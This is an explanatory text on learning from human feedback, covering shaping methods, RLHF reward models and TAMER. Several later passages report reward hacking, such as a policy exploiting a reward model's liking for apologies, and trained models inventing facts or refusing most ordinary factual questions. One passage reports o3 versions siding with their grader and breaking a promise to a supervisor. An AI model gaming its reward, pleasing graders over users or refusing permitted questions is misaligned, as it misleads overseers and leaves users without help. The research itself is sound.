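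Any potential is safe, but a poor one can slow learning. The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. In the corridor, this is 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for the first three cells and 0 for the goal. Every move Right then earns a total of 0, while Left earns -0.081, -0.171 and -0.19 in cells 1, 2 and 3. The agent can tell after one step how much a mistake reduces its long-run return, without waiting for value estimates to spread back from the goal. Nobody has this function before training, so designers approximate it. For a grid where moves succeed 80 per cent of the time and each carries a penalty of 1, Klassen describes a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, which roughly estimates the total penalty still to come. For a task with flags to collect in order, the potential can rise with the number of flags collected so far.

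The guarantee has a price, which becomes visible in the Q-learning update. With potential-based reward, the temporal-difference error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q′(s′, a′) − Q′(s, a)

which we can regroup as

r + γ max [Q′(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q′(s, a) + Φ(s)]

This is the ordinary error for an agent whose estimates are Q′ + Φ. An agent that starts with estimates of 0 and receives the extra reward from potential-based shaping therefore learns exactly as if it had started with an estimate of Φ(s) for every action in each state s and received no extra reward. Eric Wiewiora proved this equivalence in 2003.

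Adding feedback as a potential doesn't change which policies are optimal, which is what a trainer wants if the environment reward already describes the task correctly. It is useless if the trainer wants something the environment reward leaves out, such as a robot that avoids the carpet. In a system like Cobot, where people's feedback was the only reward, converting that feedback to a potential would leave every policy equally good.

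### Potentials for actions

A potential over states can express "cell 3 is a good place to be" but not "go Right in cell 2". Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003), in *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, extended the method to potentials that depend on both the state and the action:

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a)

Here a′ is the action the agent takes next. The terms cancel along a path as before, but leave −Φ(s₀, a₀), which depends on the first action. Different actions in the same state can therefore lose different amounts, so the agent has to add the potential back when choosing and take the action with the highest Q′(s, a) + Φ(s, a), rather than the highest Q′(s, a) alone.

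The correction is essential because without it the agent can choose the worse action. Suppose the trainer recommends Right in cell 2 and the system sets Φ(2, Right) to 1 and every other potential to 0. After training, Q′(2, Right) is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, while Q′(2, Left) is still 0.729. An agent that ignored the correction would go Left, even though the trainer recommended Right and Right is worth more. Adding the potential back restores the values to 0.9 and 0.729. It also makes the advice work from the first visit, when all the learned estimates are 0 and Φ alone determines the choice.

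Even this form works badly for ordinary praise. Harutyunyan and colleagues describe an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states without knowing whether one leads to the other. If the expert sets both potentials to 1 and the action does lead from the first state to the second, then without discounting, the extra reward for taking it in the first state is 1 − 1 = 0, so the advice has no effect there. In the corridor, potentials of 1 for Right in cells 2 and 3 turn the praise for the first move into 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, a small punishment.

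For clicks to fit a potential, a trainer would have to penalize each step back by exactly as much as the step forward was rewarded, after discounting. In the corridor, the trainer would also have to subtract a full point when the agent reached the goal from cell 3. People don't do this. Nearly everyone in Ho and colleagues' first experiment created a positive reward cycle, which no potential can produce.

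### Learning a potential from arbitrary praise

Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed that the trainer should give any feedback they like and that the system should find a matching potential. If R† is the reward the trainer wants to give, the potential has to satisfy

γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = R†(s, a)

Rearranged, this reads Φ(s, a) = −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′), which is the equation for a value function whose reward is the trainer's feedback with its sign reversed. The agent can therefore learn Φ in the same way as it learns Q. After each move it updates

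Φ(s, a) ← Φ(s, a) + β [ −R†(s, a) + γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) ]

where β is a second learning rate. It then pays itself the shaping reward γΦₜ₊₁(s′, a′) − Φₜ(s, a), using the newest potential for the next move and the previous one for the move just made. The subscripts are there because Φ keeps changing during training. The method's name is dynamic potential-based advice, or DPBA.

Devlin and Kudenko proved in 2012 that a changing potential over states preserves the best policy. Harutyunyan and colleagues offered a similar proof for potentials over states and actions. In their derivation, the extra rewards add up to −Φ₀(s, a), where Φ₀ is the potential at the start of training. If Φ₀ is 0 everywhere, this sum is 0, and the agent can choose the action with the highest Q′ as usual.

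In the first experiments, DPBA agents on the 20 by 20 grid received the same advice as the agents that went round in circles, but they learned much faster than agents without advice. DPBA also did better than every alternative in the cart-pole task.

| Cart-pole method | Steps balanced at the end, best discount factor for each | Steps balanced at the end, γ = 0.8 for all |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5,115 | 5,115 |
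| Advice added directly to the reward | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| Advice used directly as a fixed potential | 8,618 | 80 |
| Fixed potential based on the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| DPBA | 9,982 | 8,662 |

The third row shows how badly a trainer's remarks can work as a potential when used without translation. Both tests used good advice, so neither showed whether bad advice could change the agent's final policy.

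### The flaw in the proof

*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) showed that it could. An agent makes a new choice at every step, so the extra rewards that matter at time t are those from that step on. They add up to −Φₜ(s, a), where Φₜ is the potential at time t. The value Φ₀ is correct only for the first move of training. After that, the difference between Q′ and Q changes as Φ changes and varies between actions, even if Φ started at 0. Devlin and Kudenko's result avoids this problem because a potential over states lowers the value of every action in a state equally at any given time.

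The corridor shows the error. Suppose the trainer gives +1 for every Right in cell 2, the agent is shuttling, and Φ has settled. Then Φ(2, Right) is −5.26 and Φ(3, Left) is −4.74. The shaping reward for going Right in cell 2 is 0.9 × (−4.74) + 5.26 = 1, and for coming back it is 0.9 × (−5.26) + 4.74 = 0. These are the trainer's original numbers. If the agent receives the same reward as under R + F and chooses actions in the same way, shuttling is again worth 5.26 to it. Harutyunyan and colleagues had proved that DPBA would reproduce the trainer's reward on average, but they regarded this as a strength.

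Behboudian and colleagues tested this in a 2-by-2 grid. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, and a simulated bad expert gave it 1 for every move away from the goal. Agents using DPBA never settled on the shortest route, and raising their initial rate of random exploration from 0.1 to 0.3 or 0.5 did not help. Agents that added the current potential Φₜ back when choosing actions found the shortest route, as the corrected proof predicts.

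The corrected method failed in a different way. With a good expert, who rewarded moves towards the goal, it learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues explain that the potential used to choose an action is newer than the potentials that shaped the estimates, so the two don't cancel while Φ is still changing. Suppose that in the corridor both learning rates are 0.5 and the agent goes Right in cell 2 for the first time. Its potentials are still 0, so the shaping reward is 0 and Q′(2, Right) stays at 0, but the praise lowers Φ(2, Right) to −0.5. On the next visit the agent compares 0 − 0.5 for Right with 0 for Left, so it avoids the move that was praised. Later updates gradually close the gap, but only after the early part of training, when advice is most valuable.

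### Taking the advice out of the reward

Behboudian and colleagues' own alternative, policy invariant explicit shaping or PIES, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns Q from the environment reward only. It learns Φ from the negated advice, as in DPBA, but in a separate table that never enters the updates of Q. When it is not exploring, it takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

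The minus sign cancels the negation of the advice, so −Φ predicts how much praise will follow. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches 0. After that, the agent is an ordinary reinforcement learner and nothing needs correcting. Judged by what remains after the trainer leaves, PIES belongs with the methods that apply feedback to action selection, although it was designed to repair a method of reward shaping.

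PIES preserves the best policy only in the long run. In the corridor with +1 for every Right in cell 2, an agent that has learned both tables well will still shuttle until ξ falls below about 0.21, the same threshold as before. This happens in the fifth episode when C is 5 and in the forty-first when C is 50. Because ξ falls only between episodes, the agent reaches that threshold only if a step limit or a random exploratory move ends each earlier episode.

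In the 2 by 2 grid, PIES found the shortest route with both the good and the bad expert. Good advice made learning only slightly faster, since an agent without advice also needs very few episodes. The gain was clearer on the 20 by 20 grid and in a cart-pole task limited to 200 steps, where PIES learned faster than both the corrected DPBA and an agent without advice.

These tests are stronger evidence for the guarantee than for the method's practical value. Behboudian and colleagues tried bad advice only in the four-cell grid. They also chose C to suit the advice, and the best value in that grid was 5 for the bad expert and 50 for the good one. A designer who already knew which kind of trainer to expect would have little need for protection against bad advice. The experts in their experiments, like those in Harutyunyan and colleagues', were fixed rules in a program. Harutyunyan and colleagues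 left human trainers to future work because people are inconsistent, which makes it harder to show that Φ settles. Φ would have to follow a trainer whose praise for the same move changes as the agent improves.

*Bandit-Based Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping for Incorporating External Advice in Reinforcement Learning* (Satsangi and Behboudian, 2023) replaces the fixed schedule with a choice made during training. At the start of each episode, the agent decides whether to follow Q or Φ, then records the reward it earned. This resembles a bandit problem, in which a gambler must find the best of several slot machines by playing them. Standard bandit algorithms assume that each machine's average payout stays the same, but here both policies are still improving. A mediocre expert can bring high returns at once, while the agent's own policy needs many episodes to catch up, so a standard algorithm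 may keep following the expert long after it should have stopped.

The simplest of their three algorithms, Lazy PIES, picks Q or Φ by coin flip until the average return from following Φ falls below that from following Q, then drops Φ permanently. In the corridor, an episode of shuttling earns no reward, so the agent would drop Φ after a few episodes in which it followed Q and reached the goal. The other two algorithms use confidence bounds to decide sooner. Satsangi and Behboudian tested all three on a two-armed bandit, a navigation task, cart-pole and the video game Pong, which the agent learned from the screen image. The algorithms sped up learning when the advice was good and still recovered the best policy when the advice was bad.

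Lazy PIES can permanently discard a good trainer after an unlucky run of episodes. The versions with confidence bounds assume that the expected return from following the advice never falls with practice, which may not hold if the trainer tires or changes their mind.

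## What happens when the reward itself is learned from human judgments?

Reward shaping needs an existing reward to add to, and many tasks don't supply one. Nobody has a formula that scores a backflip or a helpful answer, though most people can tell a good one from a bad one. A system can instead fit a function to people's judgments and train the agent on that function alone, so that R + F becomes

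R′ = r̂

where r̂ is the reward model, which predicts a reward for each action in each state.

The trainer can now teach things the environment reward leaves out, such as keeping a robot off the carpet. But potential-based shaping no longer offers protection, because there is no original task whose best policy it could preserve, and any error in the reward model becomes part of the agent's goal.

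Cobot also learned from human judgments alone, but its users had to supply every reward. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, thought this would take far too much human time for agents that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A reward model fitted to a few hundred judgments can score millions of steps that no person watches. The older system TAMER also fitted a function to feedback, but used its predictions as estimates of an action's value.

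### Learning a reward from pairs of clips

Christiano and colleagues' system runs three processes in parallel. The first uses an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm to train the policy to maximise the rewards predicted by r̂. The second shows a person pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and the person picks the better clip, calls them equal or says they can't be compared. The third keeps adjusting r̂ to fit all the comparisons so far, and the policy then trains on the updated version.

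To fit r̂, the system needs a link between rewards and choices. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted rewards summed over each clip, the probability that the person prefers the first is

P = exp(R₁) / [exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)]

This is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, and it matches Jeon and colleagues' choice formula with two options and β at 1. Predicted totals of 2 and 1 give 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or a 0.73 chance that the person prefers the first clip. Each comparison raises the predicted total of the chosen clip and lowers the other, in proportion to the predicted probability that the person would choose the other clip. The adjustment is therefore proportional to 0.27 if the person picks the first clip and 0.73 if they pick the second. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random 10 per cent of the time, which limits the effect of a careless click.

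In the corridor, suppose r̂ starts at 0 for every move, and the trainer prefers a clip of the agent going Right in cell 2 to a clip of it going Left there. With a step size of 1, r̂(2, Right) rises to 0.5 and r̂(2, Left) falls to −0.5. An agent trained on this reward model would move back and forth between cells 2 and 3, because doing so is worth 0.5 × 5.26 = 2.63, while going straight to the goal is worth only 0.5. The agent no longer receives the environment reward for reaching cell 4.

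A trainer who is still watching can correct this. Suppose that in the first clip of the next pair, the agent goes Right twice and reaches the goal, and in the second it goes Right and then back Left. Both clips start with the same move, so choosing the first changes only the rewards in cell 3. r̂(3, Right) rises to 0.5 and r̂(3, Left) falls to −0.5. Finishing is now worth 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, and shuttling is worth 0.26.

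Even perfect comparisons don't determine the overall level of the reward, because P depends only on the difference between two totals. Adding 0.1 to every move's reward changes no prediction about clips of equal length. In the corridor, though, it would raise the value of finishing to 1.14 and of shuttling to 1.26, since an agent that never finishes collects the extra 0.1 forever. Christiano and colleagues rescaled the predicted rewards to average zero. They also removed variation in episode length, mainly because ending an episode when a robot falls over reveals part of the task. When all episodes are equally long, adding a constant to every reward can't favour one policy over another.

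### What a few hours of comparisons could teach

Christiano and colleagues first tested the method on tasks with a known reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its performance. On eight simulated robot tasks, an agent trained with 700 human comparisons performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward. On one of these tasks, a four-legged robot learned better from people than from a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward. The people had been told to favour clips in which the robot stood upright, which turned out to be useful guidance.

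The results were more mixed on seven Atari games, where the agent learned each game from 5,500 human comparisons. It learned a good deal in most of them but never got past the first level of Qbert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it beat the same kind of algorithm trained on the real score, because people favoured any progress towards overtaking another car.

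Contractors took three to five seconds per comparison and between 30 minutes and five hours per task, and they judged less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience. The researchers made 900 comparisons themselves, in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which no reward function existed.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" used comparisons rather than scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. In the robot tasks, comparisons were also a better training signal than scores, even when each score was the clip's exact total reward. In Atari, neither was reliably better. Each comparison was more informative when people compared longer clips rather than single frames.

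When all the comparisons were collected at the start of training, some Pong agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played the same volley endlessly. As with the shuttling corridor agent, the policy was now producing behaviour that nobody had judged.

Hundreds of comparisons are still a burden for one person. Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues built an interface in which people sort clips into groups and compare whole groups (*Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). In simulations on six robot tasks, comparing groups raised the final return by 69 per cent over comparing single pairs, and in a test with experts the interface produced 87 per cent more preferences.

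### Why stored experience goes stale

Many reinforcement learning algorithms save each step as a record of the state, action, reward and next state, and learn from these records repeatedly. This works well when the reward function is fixed, but a reward model changes with every new batch of comparisons. In the corridor, a record of going Left in cell 3, saved before the second comparison, contains a reward of 0. The current model predicts −0.5, so an agent that replays the old record keeps learning that turning back carries no penalty.

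Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by using algorithms that learn from recent experience and then discard it. Those algorithms need much more experience, and the person has to stay available for longer. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) stores past experience and recalculates the reward for every saved state and action whenever the reward model changes. This takes computing time but no further human judgments. The value estimates reflect the old rewards until further updates correct them.

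PEBBLE also lets the agent explore before anyone judges it, rewarding it for reaching states unlike those it has already visited. Without this phase, the first clips show random twitching, which is hard to compare.

With 1,400 comparisons from a program that knew the true reward, PEBBLE matched an agent trained directly on that reward in three walking and running tasks. Lee and colleagues also tested an updated version of the 2017 method. With as many comparisons or more, it performed worse than the same method trained on the true reward. When they removed parts of PEBBLE one at a time on a four-legged walking task, they found that recalculating the rewards made a large difference. In another test, an agent trained on a standard hand-written reward earned the maximum score by walking on one leg, and 200 comparisons made by the researchers themselves were enough to teach it to use both.

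### From robot clips to written answers

The method that trains language models has the same parts. The state is a prompt, the action is a whole response, and the episode ends after that response. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and a reward model learns from their choices using the Bradley–Terry formula. Because the agent acts only once per episode, it can't collect the same reward again by returning to an earlier state.

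The training objective has a second term:

J(π) = E[ r̂(x, y) ] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the expected reward, the average score the reward model gives a response y when the policy π answers a prompt x. In the second term, π_ref is the policy before this stage of training, usually a language model that has already learned from example answers. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the new policy's responses. It is 0 if the two policies are identical and grows as the new policy favours responses that π_ref rarely gave.

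The coefficient β sets how strongly that distance is penalized. Suppose training raises the probability of a response from 0.01 to 0.1. The natural logarithm of the ratio is 2.3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.23 from the response's reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced ChatGPT's forerunner InstructGPT, applied this penalty to every token, or word fragment, to stop the policy from exploiting the reward model.

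The basic version collects the comparisons once, before the policy trains. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) explains why this is a problem. People judge responses from the starting policy, but training then changes the policy, so the reward model has to score responses unlike any it learned from. Nobody is there to notice a new fault and mark it down, as the trainer did in the corridor. The people comparing responses also can't see whether their judgments helped, whereas Sophie's trainers could, and used this to decide how much feedback to give. Comparisons do reduce one problem with human feedback. People tend to praise an agent less as it improves, but a person comparing two good answers still has to say which is better.

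Some systems, such as those using direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and use the human comparisons to change the policy itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) groups this method with others that learn directly from preference data.

### Over-optimisation

A policy can exploit even an isolated error in its reward model. In a case from *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had accidentally learned to score apologies highly, and the policy produced more and more of them until training collapsed.

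A small calculation shows why this can happen even when the reward model is mostly right. With the KL penalty, the policy that maximises the objective gives each response a probability proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × exp[ r̂(x, y) / β ]

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) applies this formula to a prompt with three possible responses. The starting policy produces them with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The reward model's score is 60 per cent true quality and 40 per cent an irrelevant feature. If the third response has that feature in full and the others lack it, the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64. The model ranks the two common responses correctly and overrates only the rare one.

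| Training | Chance of the overrated response | Average predicted reward | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| β = 1 | 2% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| β = 0.1 | 9% | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| β = 0.05 | 23% | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| β = 0.02 | 86% | 0.63 | 0.47 |

As the penalty weakens, the predicted reward keeps rising, but true quality rises at first and then falls below its starting point. Anyone watching only the reward model's scores would think training was going well.

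Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this pattern in language models. Human judgments were too expensive for the purpose, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled the comparisons from which smaller reward models learned, and its own scores counted as the truth. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

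R(d) = d (a − b log d)

where a and b depend on the reward model. This curve peaks and then declines, and by 2.7 times the distance of the peak the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models were barely better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping early. It kept the policy closer to its starting point but did not improve the gold score at any given distance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that the same rise and fall appears in methods without a reward model.

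More recent measurements show that the decline can be mild even when much of the optimisation is wasted. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models with a KL penalty and used the average of two larger reward models as the gold score. Between 41 and 66 per cent of the gain in predicted reward was not matched by a gain in the gold score. The gold score levelled off rather than collapsing, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the penalty.

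They also asked the models about 300 studies, laws, towns and other things that do not exist. Before reinforcement learning, the two models invented details in 83 and 95 per cent of their answers. Training against a reward model built on Qwen, a Chinese family of language models, raised this to 97 and 100 per cent. With a reward model built on Meta's Llama, the figures fell to 17 and 30 per cent. But the models trained this way also left 67 and 98 per cent of ordinary factual questions unanswered, typically telling the user how to look up the answer.

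Both reward models had learned from the same pool of comparisons and predicted unseen ones with the same accuracy, about 80 per cent. Accuracy on unseen comparisons is therefore a poor guide to what a policy will learn. *CriticHack* (2026) raises the same concern about learned visual rewards for robots. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before scoring do better on validation tests, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them.

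### Learning to please the grader

In all these cases, the policy may just have picked up habits that score well. A more worrying possibility is that a model learns to work out what its grader will reward and do that, even when its users or developers want something else. The two are hard to distinguish by behaviour, because a model that aims for the grader's approval will behave well whenever the grader rewards good behaviour.

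Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tested whether a model follows its grader's preferences or those of its users or developers. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and the users or developers preferred another, and the second set reversed these preferences. They then gave both copies the same tasks and measured whose preference each copy followed. The grader in these documents was an automatic program for scoring code, so the study is about pleasing a grader in general and did not test a reward model fitted to human comparisons.

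Højmark and colleagues applied the method to four saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from one training run without safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more, although the trend was weak on some tasks. In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and then could finish its task only by using it. After reading that the grader rewarded finished tasks and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, a late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time. When the two preferences were swapped, it did so 9 per cent of the time. The swap made much less difference to an early version, which broke its promise 40 per cent of the time before the swap and 24 per cent after.

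The 87 per cent was close to the late version's rate before it was given any of the documents, so most of the effect came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. The model became honest when honesty appeared to be rewarded, which gives little reassurance about how it would behave without a grader.

### Remedies and their limits

The obvious remedy is to collect new human judgments as the policy changes. Wolf and colleagues simulated this over four rounds, using a gold reward model in place of people. In each round, the gold model compared the latest policy's responses, a new reward model learned from the results, and the policy trained again. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, especially when each reward model learned from the comparisons of all the rounds so far. For most versions of the method, the gains diminished after three rounds, and a little over-optimisation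 remained after the fourth. Restarting the policy from its original version each time was safest, because a policy that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from what it had learned by exploiting an earlier reward model.

Fresh comparisons can also miss the behaviour that Højmark and colleagues studied. If a model behaves well because someone is judging it, the judges will see good behaviour and reward it.

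Another remedy is to train several reward models and use their average or lowest score. This works if the models make different mistakes, so that a response that one overrates is not overrated by the rest. But reward models built on the same language model tend to make the same mistakes, and Wolf and colleagues note that averaging had brought only limited improvement in earlier work. In the corridor, ten reward models trained only on the first comparison would all give shuttling a high score.

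Inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2017, treats a reward function as evidence about what its designer wanted in the situations they had in mind. In a new situation, the agent considers all the goals that fit that evidence and avoids actions that would be bad under some of them. If a wet patch appeared in the corridor, the agent would avoid it because earlier rewards would not show whether it was harmless. But if the patch lay across the only route to cell 4, this caution would stop the agent from finishing. The set of possible goals is also hard to work with when the action is a page of text.

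A reward that keeps changing can also be harder for a policy to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied language models whose reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria that another model checks for each response. In training on medical questions, the score from a stronger judge peaked at 31 per cent around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72 per cent. The researchers then left out a random 30 or 50 per cent of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick would always raise the reward. On science questions, this raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 6 to 7 points for the largest model. The score still fell by 16 to 18 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when every criterion was kept.

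Wang and colleagues tried spot checks, replacing the reward model's score with the gold score on a random share of responses and penalizing responses that the reward model had overrated. Checking 20 per cent of responses with small penalties worked better than checking 2 per cent with penalties ten times as large. Spot checks, like the use of a stronger judge in the rubric study, require a better evaluator than the reward model, and such an evaluator is usually too expensive to use on every response.

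### How much of the judging do models do now?

In 2017, people made every comparison and the reward model generalised from them. By 2026, models were also making many of the comparisons. When a program can check the answer, as with mathematics or code that has to pass tests, training can use the result as the reward. For other tasks, Yang and colleagues describe having a model score responses against a rubric as a standard method. In their experiments, a model judged every response during training.

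Systems differ in how much human judgment they still use. In *Many Voices, One Reward* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), models write the criteria from several points of view, without human annotation, and the resulting scores serve as the reward. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), people compare research reports, and these comparisons train a model to write criteria that would rank the reports the same way. A different model does the scoring. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses preference pairs to train both the writer of the criteria and the judge, whereas earlier methods took the judge's training labels from leading language models. The last two systems use human judgments to train the evaluator, but people do not evaluate the policy as it learns.

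Cost explains much of the shift. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, estimate that a human comparison costs $1.30 and a model-made one about one cent, including the cost of the conversation being judged. A budget of $1,000 therefore buys 769 human comparisons or nearly 100,000 model-made ones for training a model to be helpful. The researchers trained three language models on each kind, using direct preference optimisation, and had another model judge the results.

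At every budget up to $1,000, the model-made comparisons did at least as well as the human ones. With $13,000 of human comparisons, two of the three models beat the best model-made result on helpfulness, but none did on summarising. A model scored the results, which may have favoured the model-made data. Banerjee and colleagues compared 50 of its verdicts per task with those of two team members, and its verdicts matched theirs about as often as theirs matched each other. On helpfulness, the human data was still improving the results at $13,000, while the model-made data brought little improvement after the first few hundred dollars, probably because one small model had written all the responses and one model had judged them.

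## What happens when feedback is read as an estimate of an action's value?

A reward model scores one move at a time, so the agent still has to add up scores over later moves to estimate each move's long-term value. A trainer who understands the task may already have considered those later consequences. In checkers, for example, a trainer can object to a move that loses no pieces if they can see that it will lose the game. *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents* (Knox, Fasel and Stone, 2009) argues that such a judgment is closer to an action's long-term value than to its immediate reward. On this view, the click in cell 2 is a rough estimate of Q(2, Right), and the agent doesn't need to add later clicks to it.

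### TAMER, step by step

Knox and colleagues built this idea into TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement. TAMER ignores any environment reward and learns only a human feedback model, H. At each time step, the program does the following:

1. It checks for feedback since the last step.
2. If there is any, it compares the feedback with what H predicted for the latest move and adjusts H to reduce the difference.
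3. It observes the new state and takes the action with the highest H.

The second step is ordinary supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples paired with correct answers. Here the examples are moves and the answers are the trainer's scores.

Suppose H starts at 0 throughout the corridor, each adjustment corrects half the error, and the trainer clicks +1 each time the agent chooses Right in cell 2. H(2, Right) rises to 0.5 after the first click, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. H never passes 1, because it predicts a single click rather than a running total. When the system added the same praise to the reward, shuttling between cells 2 and 3 made the estimate climb towards 5.26.

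The TAMER agent now goes Right whenever it is in cell 2. In cell 3 it predicts 0 for both actions, so it prefers neither going back for more praise nor moving on to the goal. If it breaks ties by coin flip, it takes 6 moves on average to get from cell 1 to the goal, compared with 12 for an untrained agent and 3 for the best policy. If it breaks ties by taking the first action on its list, and that action is Left, it never leaves cell 1.

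TAMER is also equivalent to maximising human reward with a discount factor of 0. The agent then ignores future rewards, so if the reward is H, the best action is the one with the highest H. We can therefore describe the same program as treating feedback as a reward and never looking ahead, or as treating it as a value that makes looking ahead unnecessary. In both descriptions, the trainer has to consider the consequences of each action because the agent doesn't.

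In practice TAMER only compares actions available in the same state, so trainers' scores have to rank those actions correctly but don't have to equal their true values, which are discounted totals. This helps because people's scores for the virtual dogs did not behave like values. It also does little harm if trainers praise less over time, because the program above skips steps without feedback and leaves H unchanged. Praise for the wrong action is more damaging. The people in Ho and colleagues' first experiment who praised almost any step onto the path could teach a TAMER agent to walk away from the house.

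TAMER's main attraction was speed. In *Training a Tetris Agent via Interactive Shaping*, Knox and Stone compared it with published results for agents that learned Tetris without a trainer.

| Method | Lines cleared per game by game 3 | Lines cleared per game at its best | Games needed to reach its best |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAMER | 66 | 66 | 3 |
| Relational reinforcement learning | 5 | 50 | 120 |
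| Policy iteration | about 0 | 3,183 | 1,500 |
| Genetic algorithm | about 0 | 586,103 | 3,000 |
| Cross-entropy method | about 0 | 348,895 | 5,000 |

A TAMER agent played decently after three games with a trainer, but most of the other methods eventually did far better. The agent learns only from its trainer's feedback, so it can't learn to distinguish between moves that the trainer treats as the same.

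### From one praised move to many

The corridor agent has no basis for choosing a move in cells 1 and 3 because it stores H as a table, with a separate entry for each move in each cell. Suppose instead that each adjustment also changes the entries for the same move in neighbouring cells by half as much. The first click then sets H for Right to 0.25 in cell 1, 0.5 in cell 2 and 0.25 in cell 3, and the agent moves straight to the goal. If the correct move in cell 3 were Left, the same generalisation would mislead the agent until the trainer corrected it.

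In larger tasks, the agent rarely sees the same state twice, so H has to generalise well. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) used a neural network for H so that an agent could learn the Atari game Bowling from the screen image. Each state consisted of two frames, or 51,200 pixel values, which is far too many for a network to learn to interpret from a few minutes of feedback. *Deep TAMER* therefore trained most of the network beforehand, without human feedback, to compress the frames into 100 numbers from which a second network could rebuild them. The trainer's feedback only had to fit the small remaining part, which predicted a score for each of the four actions.

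Deep TAMER also used each click many times. It stored the feedback with the moves it might refer to and learned from this store every 10 time steps, while people gave feedback about once every 25. The stored feedback was the trainer's own judgment, so it would become outdated only if the trainer's standards changed, whereas stored rewards from a reward model become outdated when the model changes.

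After 10 minutes of practice, nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes. The agents' average score passed that of their trainers after seven minutes, and six of the nine agents ended up better than their own trainers. Another nine people used the original TAMER with a linear model on the same images, and their agents learned nothing useful. Leading deep reinforcement learning methods of the time scored between 35 and 70 out of 270 after days of training.

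This was a notable result in 2017, but Bowling is an unusually convenient game for it. Only a few actions per ball matter, and trainers tended to give feedback two to four seconds after the throw, once they had seen how many pins fell. Because they were reporting a result, the experiment hardly tested whether people can foresee the long-term value of an action.

### How far ahead should the agent look?

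When the reward comes from the environment, designers rarely set the discount factor γ below 0.9. In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) noticed that systems trained by people usually discounted the future more steeply. Cobot used 0.7 and Sophie 0.75. One project used 0.99, but its time steps lasted only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second away counted for about 13 per cent of its value.

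Knox and Stone suspected that people's preference for praise was the reason. Of 46 people who had trained TAMER agents in earlier studies, 45 gave more praise than punishment, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight trainers whose Tetris agents couldn't clear ten lines per game gave more praise.

Praise can teach an agent to avoid the goal, even if the trainer never makes a mistake, when the agent takes future rewards into account. Suppose the corridor agent receives no environment reward, and its trainer correctly gives +1 for every move Right. In cell 3, going Right earns 1 and ends the episode. Moving Left and then Right forever has a discounted return of γ/(1 − γ²), which is more than 1 once γ exceeds about 0.62.

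Knox and Stone's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward* reports two experiments that tested this. The first used mountain car, a task in which a car has to rock back and forth between two hills to gain enough speed to reach the top of one. The researchers used each of 19 human feedback models from an earlier TAMER study as the reward function for new agents, with 15 discount factors (γ) from 0 to 1. With γ at 1, all 19 models led to the worst possible performance, and with γ at 0.99, 18 did. Agents often performed well at first and then collapsed. All 19 models predicted more human reward per episode at γ = 1 than at γ = 0, so the agents succeeded at the objective the designers had set but failed at the task.

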